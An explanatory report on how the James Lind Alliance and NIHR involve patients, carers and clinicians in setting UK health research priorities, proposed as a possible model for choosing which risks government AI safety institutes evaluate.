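# Public involvement in health research priorities as a model for choosing which AI risks to test

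## What does public involvement in setting research priorities mean?

Public involvement in research means that members of the public help shape research, either by working with scientists or by carrying it out themselves. In British health research, which has a long record of public involvement, patients and carers sit on advisory groups, comment on funding applications and help decide which unanswered questions deserve study first. Researchers call ranking these questions priority setting.

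Researchers typically decide which questions to answer, and funding organisations decide what to pay for, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. Katherine Cowan writes in *Who decides the priorities for medical research?* that industry also helps set the agenda. The James Lind Alliance (JLA), which Cowan advises, instead brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten questions about one condition or area of care that they most want research to answer.

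The approach may be useful outside medicine. Several governments now run institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangers, and someone has to choose which dangers to test for.

### Taking part, being informed and helping to shape

The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main public funder of applied health research in England, distinguishes between participation, engagement and involvement, which people often use interchangeably. In NIHR's *Briefing notes for researchers* (2021), participation means taking part in a study, for example by joining a clinical trial or filling in a questionnaire. Engagement means that researchers tell people about research, at science festivals and open days or through television and newspapers. Involvement is a partnership in which patients, carers and other members of the public influence the research. They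 might hold a grant jointly with scientists, sit on a steering group or interview participants.

In an imaginary trial of a new inhaler, a woman with asthma who uses the inhaler and reports her symptoms is a participant. Her neighbour, who hears about the trial at a hospital open day, is the audience for engagement. Involvement happens if another patient tells the researchers, before the trial begins, that breathlessness at night is more troubling than anything their instruments record, and they change what they measure.

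Involvement and participation are harder to tell apart when researchers ask people for their opinions. Under NIHR's definitions, a focus group that supplies data for a study counts as participation, while a similar conversation that helps decide what the study will be counts as involvement. The distinction matters in practice because researchers don't need ethical approval to have members of the public plan or advise on a study. An opinion poll about AI can record what people fear, but it involves them in research only if someone uses the answers to decide what to study.

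The public can also be involved to different degrees. PiiAF's *Glossary*, part of a framework for assessing the impact of public involvement, lists consultation, collaboration and control. Roughly, in consultation researchers ask for the public's views and then decide alone, in collaboration they share the decision with the public, and in control the public decides. Organisations also use different terms. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, treats involvement as one form of engagement, while NIHR now also uses "public partnerships" for its work with patients and communities.

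### The question, the method and the result

In any study, someone has to decide which question to ask, how to investigate it and what the result shows. James Lind, the eighteenth-century Scottish naval surgeon after whom the James Lind Alliance (JLA) is named, made all three decisions himself. Scurvy was killing people and nobody agreed on a cure, so he asked which of the proposed remedies worked. He compared six of them in one trial and concluded that oranges and lemons were far better than the rest. Any sailor could have told him that scurvy deserved attention, but recognising that the remedies needed a fair comparison, and judging how much to believe the result, took a different kind of knowledge.

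Public involvement can reach all three decisions. PiiAF's definition covers the focus of research as well as how researchers carry it out, analyse it and publicise it. In practice, each instance of involvement often affects only one decision. *Involvement Type Code Descriptions* (2025), from the website People in Research, describes a case that concerns only the question. Researchers discussed several ideas for their next project with a group of women who had experienced domestic abuse. The women gave high priority to research on how GPs could better identify and support children affected by domestic violence, and this influenced the researchers' choice of project. The account doesn't mention the women choosing a sample or judging whether a form of support worked. NIHR's guidance gives an example of involvement in method, in which community members advise on a study's design and communication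 so that more people from their community join the study and stay in it.

The James Lind Alliance (JLA) helps choose research questions. Its *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* acknowledges that the resulting lists are not usually worded precisely enough for funders to use immediately, so others have to design the studies. Researchers who do not treat patients cannot vote on the ranking, though they may help with the rest of the process.

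### Who counts as lay

Lay input means views from people who are not taking part as technical or professional experts in the subject. "Lay" therefore describes a person's relation to a subject and implies little about their education. The Health Research Authority's *REC member roles and designations* covers the committees that review the ethics of British health research. Under rules in force since 28 April 2026, their lay members must have no professional experience or qualifications in health or social care and no part in setting up or delivering such research. Veterinary surgeons, people with science degrees, and statisticians who have never worked on healthcare research can all qualify. By the same reasoning, a heart surgeon is a lay person when the subject is how to test a chatbot.

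Patients are lay people in this sense, but they also have experience of illness. PiiAF uses the term "lay experts" for people who have lived with an illness or used a service but do not see themselves primarily as researchers or health professionals. Someone who has had diabetes for twenty years knows what it is like to manage the disease through a working day, but may not know how many patients a trial needs. Doctors can be patients too. People in Research's *About Public Involvement* describes everyone as an actual or potential user of health services, but still distinguishes the public's perspective from that of people with a professional role in those services.

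In interviews for Healthtalk's *How do people who get involved want to be known?*, some people felt that the word "lay" implied a lack of skill or status. Mary, a mental health user consultant, wanted to reclaim it for people without a professional background, and found it confusing that ethics committees applied it to retired professionals. The Health Research Authority's new rules partly match her view because they class retired clinicians with healthcare members, but they still count lawyers and academic ethicists as lay.

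James Lind Alliance (JLA) partnerships include clinicians as well as patients and carers. Since its early days, the JLA has used "clinicians" to include nurses, therapists and social service professionals as well as doctors, and "patients" to include carers' groups and charities that speak for people who cannot speak for themselves. A JLA list therefore contains the priorities that lay people and practitioners could agree on, which may differ from those patients would have chosen alone.

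### How the James Lind Alliance began

The James Lind Alliance (JLA) was founded in 2004. The JLA itself gives that year, and *Ideometrics*, a paper on ways of generating and ranking ideas, traces the first published description of the JLA to an article in *The Lancet* in the same year. Some accounts, including *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, give 2003, but that is when its parent programme, the James Lind Initiative, began. According to *The James Lind Initiative* (Chalmers, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019), the Medical Research Council and the Department of Health appointed Iain Chalmers and Patricia Atkinson to set up a forum on randomised controlled trials, which compare treatments by assigning them to patients at random. The two launched the Initiative in 2003, and it ran until 2018. Its first strand of work was developing the JLA.

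Newcastle University names three founders of the James Lind Alliance. Iain Chalmers, a health services researcher, had co-founded the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that prepares systematic reviews of medical evidence. Nick Partridge had chaired INVOLVE, an organisation that promoted public involvement in research, and John Scadding came from the Royal Society of Medicine. They named the alliance after Lind because he had responded to uncertainty about a treatment by testing it.

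In an August 2005 introduction to its work, the James Lind Alliance set out the principles that tackling uncertainty about the effects of treatments should become a much more routine part of clinical practice, and that patients and clinicians should agree together which uncertainties matter most. These principles responded to a complaint that industry and academics were neglecting questions that patients and clinicians cared about. At the time, the Alliance covered only treatments and not the causes, frequency or diagnosis of illness, reasoning that most questions sent to information services for patients and clinicians were about the effects of treatments. Many partnerships now also cover prevention, diagnosis and the organisation of care.

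NIHR took over responsibility for the JLA in 2013 and still funds its coordination. The JLA has facilitated more than two hundred partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*.

### AI safety institutes and their evaluations

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain announced its own in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) gives its purpose as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute is not a regulator, and under its founding terms it neither declares systems safe nor bears responsibility for companies' decisions to release them. It can offer knowledge, much of it from evaluations,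 which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to the people who use it. In the founding paper, the government expected early evaluations to cover the help AI might give to criminals and other attackers, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards and the possibility that people could lose control of it.

Persuasion was one of the subjects on that early list. In a simple hypothetical test of it, researchers ask several hundred volunteers how strongly they agree with a political proposal. Half of the volunteers then discuss the proposal with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, while the others talk with the same chatbot about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone answers the original question again. If opinions shift further in the group that heard the arguments, the difference measures how persuasive the chatbot was.

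The volunteers in this test are participants and have no say in it. Other people chose to test persuasion rather than, for example, whether the chatbot gives harmful medical advice. Others also decided the number of volunteers and the wording of the question, and someone will have to judge whether a shift of a few points is dangerous. Of these decisions, only the choice to test persuasion belongs to the evaluation agenda, the set of risks and questions that an institute chooses to test. Could members of the public help set that agenda, while specialists design the tests and judge the results?

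### Fairness and usefulness

Supporters of public involvement argue that it is fair and that it makes research more useful. NIHR holds that people affected by research have a right to a say in it, and links involvement to citizenship and public accountability. Cowan points out that patients and the public also pay for research through taxes and charitable donations. NIHR also expects involvement to raise topics that academics and health professionals would not have suggested, and to direct studies towards the symptoms that patients care about. Official statements tend to combine the two reasons. NHS England's *Shared commitment to further public involvement in research* affirms that people have a right to be involved and, in the next sentence, that involvement can improve the quality and impact of research.

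Whether public involvement is fair and whether it makes research more useful are separate questions that need different evidence. Judging fairness means looking at who was invited, who came, and whether anything they said could change the outcome. A partnership could pass that test and still produce the same list that experts would have written, in which case it would not have made research more useful. Showing usefulness is much harder, because it requires knowing which studies happened only because of the list, and whether they did more good than the research they displaced. Cowan, who argues for the JLA's approach and reports several studies that address its priorities, concedes that nobody can yet tell how many lives the resulting research has saved or how many symptoms it has relieved.

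Evidence that public involvement improves one decision in a study does not show that it improves another. If a community's advice brings more of its members into a trial, that is a reason to seek lay input on methods, but it leaves open whether lay people choose better research questions. Similar care is needed with an often-cited 2009 estimate by Chalmers and Paul Glasziou that more than 85% of investment in biomedical research is avoidably wasted. As Chalmers and colleagues recount, later work divided the waste among five sources, including poor design and biased reporting, and deciding what research to fund was only one of them. Better priorities could therefore recover at most part of the loss.

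How much proof of usefulness people demand depends partly on their values. PiiAF describes an ongoing tension in debates about involvement between values such as objectivity and values such as partnership and equality. Someone who cares most about partnership may need no proof that a patient's vote improved the research, just as few people ask for proof that elections improve policy before supporting the right to vote. Similarly, a fairness argument for public involvement in AI evaluations could rest on how many people AI systems affect, even if lay panels never named a risk that specialists had missed. An argument from usefulness would need examples of such risks and some reason to think that testing for them was worth the specialists' time.

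## How does a priority-setting partnership arrive at its top ten?

A priority-setting partnership, one run of the James Lind Alliance (JLA) method, starts when its organisers ask patients, carers and clinicians for questions in an open survey. They merge similar questions into a longlist and remove any that research has already answered. They then use a second survey to cut the longlist to a shortlist. At a final workshop, 12 to 30 people rank the shortlist and agree on the top ten. The JLA sets out the rules in version 10 of its Guidebook (James Lind Alliance, 2021) and expects a partnership to take 12 to 18 months to agree its priorities.

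### Who runs a partnership and who may vote

Anyone with a connection to the topic, such as a patient or a researcher, can start a partnership. The first step is to form a steering group, usually of about 12 people, which must include patients, carers and clinicians. Many members come from charities or professional bodies, through which they can reach other people. The group meets about once a month, defines the scope, publicises the surveys and is responsible for the main decisions.

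A JLA Adviser chairs the meetings. Advisers are self-employed facilitators whom the JLA trains and the partnership pays. They don't need expert knowledge of the condition. Their job is to keep the process fair and to stop any one person or organisation from dominating it.

Researchers who do not treat patients cannot vote, even if they lead the partnership. They can still sit on the steering group, where their experience helps turn priorities into studies. Clinicians who also do research may vote if they still see patients and declare their interests. The James Lind Alliance (JLA) does not invite drug companies to take part. Commercial providers of care, such as high-street pharmacists, have sometimes joined steering groups without voting. The JLA reasons that people might see researchers and industry as having a stake in the result, and that both already have other ways to influence what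 scientists study.

Partnerships have to find their own money, because NIHR's funding for the JLA does not normally extend to them. They are not allowed to take money directly from a company that could profit from the result. The Guidebook gives no standard price, since costs depend on the breadth of the topic and on how much staff time and meeting space the partners donate. It estimates that a coordinator needs at least one or two days a week, or roughly 50 to 150 working days over 12 to 18 months. The person who handles the data needs another 20 to 30 days, and the Adviser about ten. The workshop requires at least two more Advisers.

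### From survey answers to a longlist

The first survey is open-ended. Partnerships invite people to write about what is important to them, rather than asking for "research questions", so that those who know nothing about research feel able to reply. They ask clinicians more specifically to recall moments in a consultation when they did not know how to treat the patient. The survey usually stays open for two or three months. The JLA sets no target for responses, and the numbers vary widely. The partnership on life after stroke received 548 questions from 106 people, while the one on bipolar disorder received 14,398 from 3,285.

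An information specialist then works through the answers, sets aside those outside the scope, groups the rest by theme and writes one summary question for each cluster of similar answers. Where possible, the summary question names a group of patients, a treatment, something to compare it with and an outcome. Organisers may also add research gaps that they find in published reviews and clinical guidelines. The usual result is a longlist of 40 to 70 questions, according to *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*

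If merging leaves too many questions, the steering group has to cut some. The stillbirth partnership gave lower priority to questions that came from only one person or one type of respondent. The dementia partnership removed questions that were based on one or two responses, but staff on the Alzheimer's Society helpline checked the removed questions for any that mattered to people unlikely to have completed the survey.

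Writing the summary questions takes much interpretation. The Guidebook reproduces some answers to the survey on mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos. One bereaved carer wrote that the family's GP had visited or phoned regularly. Another described a hospice nurse who made home visits and was always available by phone, and a patient was glad to have numbers to ring. None of these comments was a question, but from them and similar ones the partnership produced a question about whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. That question may well be worth studying, but none of the three comments mentions weekly calls, chemotherapy or hospital admissions.

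The James Lind Alliance acknowledges that this stage is subjective. As a safeguard, it has patients, carers and clinicians on the steering group review the wording, and it publishes a spreadsheet linking each summary question to the original answers, so anyone can check the interpretation, but only after the partnership has finished. *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership* (Madden and Morley, 2016) reflects on a partnership on pressure ulcers and describes "hard" ideals about evidence meeting "soft" participatory practices. *A proposed methodology for uncertainty extraction and verification in priority setting partnerships* (Grindlay, Davis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for both this sorting and the evidence check that follows, using a partnership on hand and wrist conditions as an example.

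### When a question counts as unanswered

The JLA calls an unanswered question an evidence uncertainty. It relies mainly on systematic reviews, which search worldwide for reliable studies of a question and analyse them together. A question counts as unanswered in either of two cases:

- No up-to-date, reliable systematic review addresses it.
- An up-to-date systematic review addresses it and shows that the answer is still uncertain.

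The JLA recommends treating a review as up to date if it is less than three years old. At a minimum, partnerships should search the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, the guidelines of the national bodies NICE and SIGN, and guidance from the relevant medical Royal Colleges.

A review may not settle a question, so partnerships need a way to interpret its results. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes two criteria that early partnerships used for questions about treatments. The first is statistical. A review usually reports a treatment's estimated effect with a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes "no effect", the treatment might do nothing, and the question stays open. The second criterion is clinical and requires someone with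 relevant knowledge to confirm that a statistically significant result also matters to patients.

Suppose a review pools several trials of breathing exercises for asthma and estimates that people who do them have 0.85 times the usual risk of an attack. If the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.10, the question is unanswered, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. If it runs from 0.75 to 0.95, the exercises probably help, but a clinician would have to judge whether the benefit is large enough to matter before the partnership could treat the question as answered.

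The information specialist usually carries out the search, and the steering group decides what evidence to accept and what to do with questions that research has partly answered. The group and the Adviser sign off a form explaining how they checked the questions, and the JLA publishes it. For questions about diagnosis or the organisation of care, systematic reviews may not be the best source, and the group can choose others.

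These rules make it fairly easy for a question to stay on the list. The James Lind Alliance (JLA) judges certainty by reviews rather than single trials, so a large, convincing new trial would not normally remove a question if no review had yet covered it. An ongoing study does not remove a question either, although knowing about it can save a funder from paying for the same work twice. A question could even become unanswered again just because its latest review had turned three years old. The JLA asks only that the search be proportionate and that the questions be "broadly unanswered". That seems reasonable for a list of topics, but anyone planning a study would need to recheck the evidence.

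The check can also show that a question has already been answered but the answer has not reached the people who need it. The dementia partnership passed such questions to the Alzheimer's Society's communications team, and the psoriasis partnership made videos in which health professionals discussed them.

### The second survey

In the second survey, patients, carers and clinicians choose from the longlist the ten questions that matter most to them. Some partnerships also ask them to rank the ten. The JLA advises against asking people to rate every question for importance, because the average ratings are too close together to separate the questions.

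Partnerships count the votes of patients and carers separately from those of clinicians. The oral and dental health partnership, for example, had 38 questions. In each group, the most popular question scored 38 points, the next 37, and so on down to 1. The organisers added each question's two scores and took the top 25 questions to the workshop.

Scoring by position gives the two groups equal weight however many people respond from each, so each member of the smaller group has more influence. If 900 patients and carers and 100 clinicians voted, each clinician would have roughly nine times as much influence as each patient or carer. The JLA accepts this imbalance so that the two groups can be equal partners, and the same rule can protect patients when clinicians outnumber them.

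Adding the scores works less well when the groups disagree, because a question that one group ranks near the top and the other near the bottom can miss the shortlist. In the type 2 diabetes partnership, more than 1,500 people voted on 114 questions, and patients' and clinicians' priorities differed markedly, so the steering group did not combine the rankings. It shortlisted every question in either group's top ten, which gave 23, and added one more from the top ten of black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents. The decision was defensible, and the partnership published it, but the steering group made it after seeing the votes.

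### Ranking the shortlist at the workshop

The shortlist usually has 20 to 30 questions. Before the workshop, each participant ranks all of them privately. The JLA then uses an adapted form of the nominal group technique, in which everyone gives an opinion in turn before the group discusses and ranks the options. Taking turns makes it harder for the most confident people to take over. Name badges leave out titles for a similar reason.

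The participants split into three groups, each with a mix of patients, carers and clinicians. An Adviser facilitates each group. Everyone names the questions they consider most and least important, usually three of each. Each group then arranges a set of cards, one per question, into a single ranking. The backs of the cards can show how patients and clinicians voted in the second survey.

The organisers add up each question's ranks across the three groups, and the question with the lowest total comes first. After lunch, the participants form three new groups, each containing at least one person from every morning group, and revise the combined order. The organisers add up the ranks again, and then everyone meets to discuss the result and settle the top ten, voting if they cannot agree.

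A small invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Three groups rank four questions, and only the top two will make the final list.

| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Combined place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3rd |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1st |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2nd |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4th |

Question B wins because every group ranked it second, while question D finishes last even though one group ranked it first. Adding ranks favours questions that everyone finds fairly important over those that a minority cares about intensely.

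The groups now mix, and each new group includes someone who heard the case for D in the morning. Suppose the case persuades people.

| Question | New group 1 | New group 2 | New group 3 | Total | Combined place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4th |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1st |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3rd |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2nd |

D has replaced C in the top two. Without the second round, an argument that only one group had heard would have had little effect on the result.

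Because only three rankings are added together, one group can also move a question a long way. If group 2 had swapped its first and third choices in the morning, C would have fallen from second place to joint last. The James Lind Alliance concedes that different people on a different day could produce a different list, so the difference between tenth and eleventh place means little. The JLA still values the discussion because participants learn from one another's experience, which they cannot do in a survey. It could measure how much the list depends on who attends by giving the same shortlist to two separate workshops.

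Crowe and colleagues, including several of the method's developers, say the discussions are often emotive and that facilitators use time pressure to keep groups on task. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the JLA devised an online version with four smaller groups and about 15 questions. It drops the final round, in which everyone settles the order together, because facilitators rely on body language to tell whether a large group really agrees.

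After the workshop, the partnership publishes the top ten and the full ranking of the questions considered there, with a short note on why each one matters and the number of people who took part at each stage. The steering group then takes the list to researchers and funders, who are not obliged to act on it.

### The Sight Loss and Vision partnership

The partnership on sight loss and vision is a large-scale example of the method. Its first survey ran from 1 May to 31 July 2012 and drew 4,461 questions from 2,220 people. According to Fight for Sight's *How we did it*, 17% of respondents were healthcare professionals and more than 60% had sight loss or an eye condition.

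The organisers removed duplicates and questions outside the scope, and passed questions better suited to social research to another organisation. This left 686 questions, according to Healio's *United Kingdom embraces new paradigm of patient-oriented research* (2016). *The Sight Loss and Vision Priority Setting Partnership (SLV-PSP)* (Rowe, Wormald and colleagues, 2014) reports that the second survey went to 446 patients and carers and 218 professionals. The survey left out the questions on cataract and ocular cancer. At workshops in April and May 2013, participants considered 346 questions in 12 categories of eye disease and chose the priorities for each category.

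A more typical partnership produces one list. *Australian research priorities for inherited retinal diseases* describes such a partnership, which followed the same steps with far fewer people. The partnership's 14-member steering group met ten times over 18 months, according to *Dismantling barriers to research and clinical care*.

| Stage | Sight Loss and Vision | Inherited retinal diseases, Australia |
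|---|---|---|
| People who answered the first survey | 2,220 | 69 |
| Questions they submitted | 4,461 | 223 |
| Unanswered questions after merging and checking | 686 | 41 |
| People in the second survey | 664 invited | 151 voted |
| Questions at the workshops | 346 | 16 |
| Final result | 12 lists of priorities | One top ten |

In Australia, most of the reduction came before anyone voted. Merging turned 223 questions into 42, and the evidence check removed only one of those. The people who sort the answers therefore strongly influence what voters see.

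The British partnership averaged about 29 questions per category at its workshops, close to the limit of 30 that the JLA now recommends for a single workshop. It was in effect 12 partnerships sharing a survey. Because each category had its own ranking, participants did not have to decide whether a question about cataract should be funded before one about ocular cancer. A funder with a single budget for eye research would still have to make that choice.

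Priorities also need renewing, and NIHR's ophthalmology group began updating the lists in 2020. *The UK clinical eye research strategy* reports 2,240 responses to the new survey. This time, respondents chose and ranked research questions in one or more of nine specialist surveys.

### Disagreements that the final list leaves out

A published top ten can look more settled than the discussions behind it. For *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (2020), Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had taken part in a Dutch partnership on juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a joint disease that begins in childhood. They argue that "process uncertainties", such as how organisers select participants and set up the decision-making, can influence which priorities emerge.

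Some steering group members were unsure whom they spoke for. Patients moved between describing their own illness and representing a patient organisation, and some doctors saw themselves as representing a hospital, others a profession. A few participants pressed their views harder than the rest. Academic researchers and funders were absent. Some interviewees thought that including them would make the priorities more likely to change research, while others feared that academics would promote their own projects.

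The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because they cover one partnership and only six of the 30 interviewees had attended the final workshop. Most interviewees were happy with the choice of steering group members and felt respected. None of the interviews shows that these problems moved a particular question up or down the ranking.

Other partnerships might reveal more if they reported their disagreements. An earlier review that Jongsma and colleagues cite found that published accounts contained little about disputes or what influenced decisions. The JLA already requires partnerships to publish their protocol, their evidence check and the history of every question. Readers can use these documents to trace a question from the survey to the final ranking, but the documents need not record who objected to it or what changed people's minds. Adding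 a short account of the main disputes would take little extra work. In *Establishing a multistakeholder research agenda*, Jongsma and Milota (2022) recommend planning in advance how to encourage dialogue within a partnership, which might also make disagreements easier to record.

### Who answers, and who speaks for children

People choose whether to answer the surveys, so the respondents are not a representative sample. In the Dutch arthritis partnership, highly educated people were overrepresented online, but the organisers also put paper copies in outpatient clinics and received many responses from people with less education. Few partnerships translate their surveys. The JLA suggests working through community organisations, places of worship or local radio instead, and advises steering groups to seek out groups that have not responded.

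An unrepresentative group of respondents probably does less harm in the first survey than in the second. One person is enough to raise a question in the first, and a thousand more responses from similar people may add nothing new, whereas the number of votes in the second affects which questions survive. Scoring patients' and clinicians' votes separately corrects for an imbalance between those two groups, but not for one between rich and poor patients, or between members of a charity and patients who have never heard of it. At the workshop, the James Lind Alliance gives balancing patients and clinicians priority over how representative each participant is. This makes sense for a discussion among 30 people at most, but it means that a top ten cannot show what patients in general want.

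Children are especially easy to miss because adults often answer for them. Some patients and clinicians interviewed by Jongsma and colleagues doubted that parents could represent adolescents, whose views often differ from their parents'. When the Dutch partnership noticed that few children under 15 were taking part, it held two focus groups with 10- to 13-year-olds, which produced about 90 questions. A year later, two more groups of children that age agreed on a top five. Their two highest priorities both reached the final top ten. The one they ranked first had dropped out during the workshop and returned partly because participants learned of the children's ranking.

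Postma, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Experiences and Designing Guidance*, asked children and young people who had taken part in JLA partnerships what had worked well and what needed to improve. They used the answers to write guidance for organisers on planning, running and finishing a partnership. The participants' advice can make involvement easier for the next group of children, but it cannot show what would have drawn in those who never joined. The Dutch case is more direct evidence that consulting children separately can change a list, since at least one question got its place partly because of them.

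## What does Britain's public health research funder require of applicants?

A top ten doesn't include funding, so researchers who want to study one of its questions usually have to apply for a grant, for example from NIHR. NIHR expects applicants to show how they have involved the public, to budget for more involvement and to name someone to lead it. Since November 2024 it has also required them to plan how they will include groups that research tends to leave out. Most of these rules apply whatever the research question. Several NIHR programmes also run standing calls for proposals that address JLA priorities.

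### What applicants must provide

On NIHR's standard application form for its research programmes, applicants describe how the public helped to design and plan the study, how they will involve people once it starts, how they will evaluate the effect of involvement, and how much they have budgeted for it. Those who have not involved anyone must explain why, according to the University of Oxford's advice to its researchers.

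Many calls have two stages: a short outline, then a full application from the teams that NIHR invites. Imperial College London's *Public Involvement for Grant Applications* (2022) advises researchers to show in the outline that they will involve the public at as many points in the project as possible. In the full application they also explain how they will manage, report and evaluate that involvement, according to NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Guidance for researchers for completing PPI sections for NIHR Grants*. (PPI stands for patient and public involvement, and the BRC is a research centre that NIHR funds.)

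The Cambridge centre urges applicants to be specific. In its model answer, a team met five patients over Zoom before writing the application. The patients helped draft the lay summary and, because their experiences varied so much, suggested a short survey of another support group. Writing only that patients gave "excellent feedback" would not be enough, because the committee could not tell what the researchers had done with it.

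Oxford advises that every NIHR application must also name an involvement lead and include the cost of that person's time. The lead can be any team member with suitable skills, experience and authority, including the scientist in charge. The Cambridge centre adds that if nobody suitable is available, the team can budget for the post and recruit later. It considers experience of working with charities or community groups relevant.

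NIHR also expects teams to budget for the people they involve. *Public co-Applicants in research* (2021), by the NHS R&D Forum, Health Research Authority and NIHR, describes offering payment for people's time as a principle of public involvement. The budget should cover fees, expenses, and any training or support. The sums can be small. One NIHR award for people preparing to apply for a PhD includes £1,000 for involvement and inclusion together, according to BACCN's *NIHR Pre Doctoral Award Partnership*.

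Finally, applicants write a summary in plain English. Oxford tells its researchers that the summary should make sense to someone with no medical training and describe the study adequately on its own.

NIHR does not require a public co-applicant, meaning a member of the public who helps develop the application and then shares responsibility for managing or delivering the study. A team that includes one usually has to explain what the person will do and why, or the appointment can look tokenistic. Some funders may conclude that a team has failed to involve the public if its co-applicant is a doctor who joined as a patient and there is no wider involvement.

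### Committees with public members

NIHR's funding committees include members of the public, who assess applications alongside researchers and other professionals. Shaping Our Lives' *Opportunity to join The National Institute for Health and Care Research* advertised for new public members in early 2026. NIHR wanted people with lived experience or a good understanding of involvement, and particularly encouraged people aged 18 to 40 to apply, an age group its committees lacked. NIHR offered training in reviewing applications.

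Oxford lists what committees consider when they judge involvement:

- whether the public took part from the beginning and made a difference to the proposal
- whether contributors know the condition and will stay involved
- whether the budget is large enough for the activities planned
- whether involvement is part of the project or merely tokenism

Committees also consider whether patients would want to join the study and whether they would rank the research as highly important. The University of Oxford warns its staff that NIHR is "highly unlikely" to fund research without public involvement throughout. This warning is not based on a measured rejection rate, but NIHR confirms that applicants' answers about involvement influence its decisions. The national Research Ethics Service also asks about involvement when it assesses a study.

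Applicants have little space to make their case at the outline stage. In NIHR's *RfPB Under-represented disciplines and specialisms* (2025), a call for research by nurses and midwives, the outline research plan is limited to five pages. NIHR recommends up to two pages for the background and about two for the design and timetable. That leaves about a page for public involvement, inclusion and plans for using the findings.

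### The inclusion condition

On 27 November 2024, NIHR (2024) made inclusion a separate condition of funding for new awards in its domestic programmes. Applicants must show how their research will address inequalities in health and social care. They must also budget for inclusion and consider it at every stage, from the research question and choice of participants to the analysis and publication of findings. NIHR reasons that research has not always taken place where need is greatest, so its benefits may not reach everyone.

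Inclusion is different from involvement. Researchers could recruit widely in poor coastal towns without asking anyone there what to study, and a group of patients could help design a trial that excludes everyone who does not speak English. The inclusion condition would mainly address the second problem, since NIHR particularly emphasises how teams select participants. But inclusion and involvement overlap. At a 2024 seminar, NIHR advised applicants to show how a diverse group of public contributors could shape the research, according to NIHR Manchester BRC's *NIHR's Inclusive Research Plans (new NIHR conditions Oct'24)* (2025).

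In August 2025, NIHR was one of 42 signatories to a statement on including more older adults in research. Since 10 November 2025, applicants to its domestic programmes have also had to justify, with evidence, how their design deals with sex, gender or both. They can still leave a group out for a good reason, and NIHR gives examples of acceptable ones.

The condition applies even to researchers who recruit no participants. NIHR's *Evidence Synthesis Programme (ESP)* (2026) funds reviews of existing studies, but applicants must still explain how they have considered inclusion, sex and gender throughout the research, and state any costs.

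When it launched the condition, NIHR planned to extend it to global health and infrastructure awards within 18 months, and promised to monitor whether teams carried out their plans. According to NIHR Manchester BRC, NIHR will expect researchers to report on inclusion after the award and compare what they did with what they proposed. NIHR has acknowledged that most researchers will need time to learn, and that teams will have to compromise over money, time and feasibility.

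### Real influence or a formality?

Because committees reward involvement, researchers have a reason to make it look good in their applications. Critics call involvement "tokenism" when it gives people a place on the project but no influence over it. One contributor to *Public co-Applicants in research* says some researchers think a public co-applicant improves their chance of funding. The same person felt less involved in the study they joined as a co-applicant than in their other studies. Other contributors felt valued and listened to, and one researcher would not do research without a public co-applicant. These are a handful of anonymous remarks in a guidance document, so they show that both experiences occur but not how often.

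The requirement for a named lead has a similar weakness. Healthtalk's *Organisational support and leadership for patient and public involvement*, which draws on interviews with researchers, found that people with the title of involvement lead could have very different duties and levels of seniority. Seniority could help them work with senior clinicians and scientists and encourage good practice. A team could therefore fill in the form by naming either someone who can insist on a change to the study or a junior coordinator who books the meetings.

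A profession of public involvement staff has grown alongside the requirements. *I am there just to get on with it*, a qualitative study of these staff by Papoulias and Brady, describes them as a routine part of applied health research in the United Kingdom. This suggests that involvement exists in practice as well as on paper. It does not show how much influence the public has, because an institution can employ involvement staff and still ignore what contributors tell them.

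Published papers could help outsiders check whether research teams kept their promises to involve the public, but researchers seldom describe involvement in them, as the title of *Reporting PPI in research publications is the exception and not the rule* indicates. The article contrasts this with the close scrutiny that involvement gets in funding applications. Several journals recommend reporting involvement, but not all require it. If a paper doesn't mention involvement, readers can't tell whether any happened, because the authors may have cut it to save space.

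NIHR has responded with its *Reporting public and patient involvement (PPI) in publications guidance*, under which all research output should include proportionate information about involvement. A themed review by NIHR (2022) recommended more money for inclusive partnerships, a stronger role for public contributors on funding committees and better monitoring. These responses are sensible but mostly concern resources and paperwork. A more direct test would take a sample of finished projects, compare each with its original application, and ask the contributors separately from the researchers what had changed because of the public's involvement. A committee that sees only the application cannot do this, and may reward the teams that describe involvement best.

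### Standing calls for JLA priorities

NIHR brings public priorities into research more directly through its rolling funding opportunities, in which it invites proposals for studies that address priorities from JLA partnerships.

At least seven NIHR programmes have taken part in JLA calls since October 2024. NIHR's *Research Programme for Social Care Competition 3* (2024) included a call, as did NIHR's *Research for Patient Benefit* (2025), which funds research close to everyday health care. In the summer of 2026, Fuse's *Funding opportunities* (2026) listed a call in Health and Social Care Delivery Research, and DBTH's *Research Funding Bulletin* (2026), from an NHS library service, listed calls in Public Health Research and in Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation. MESA's *NIHR Call for Applications* (2026) listed one in Programme Grants for Applied Research, which funds groups of related projects.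 The seventh programme is Health Technology Assessment.

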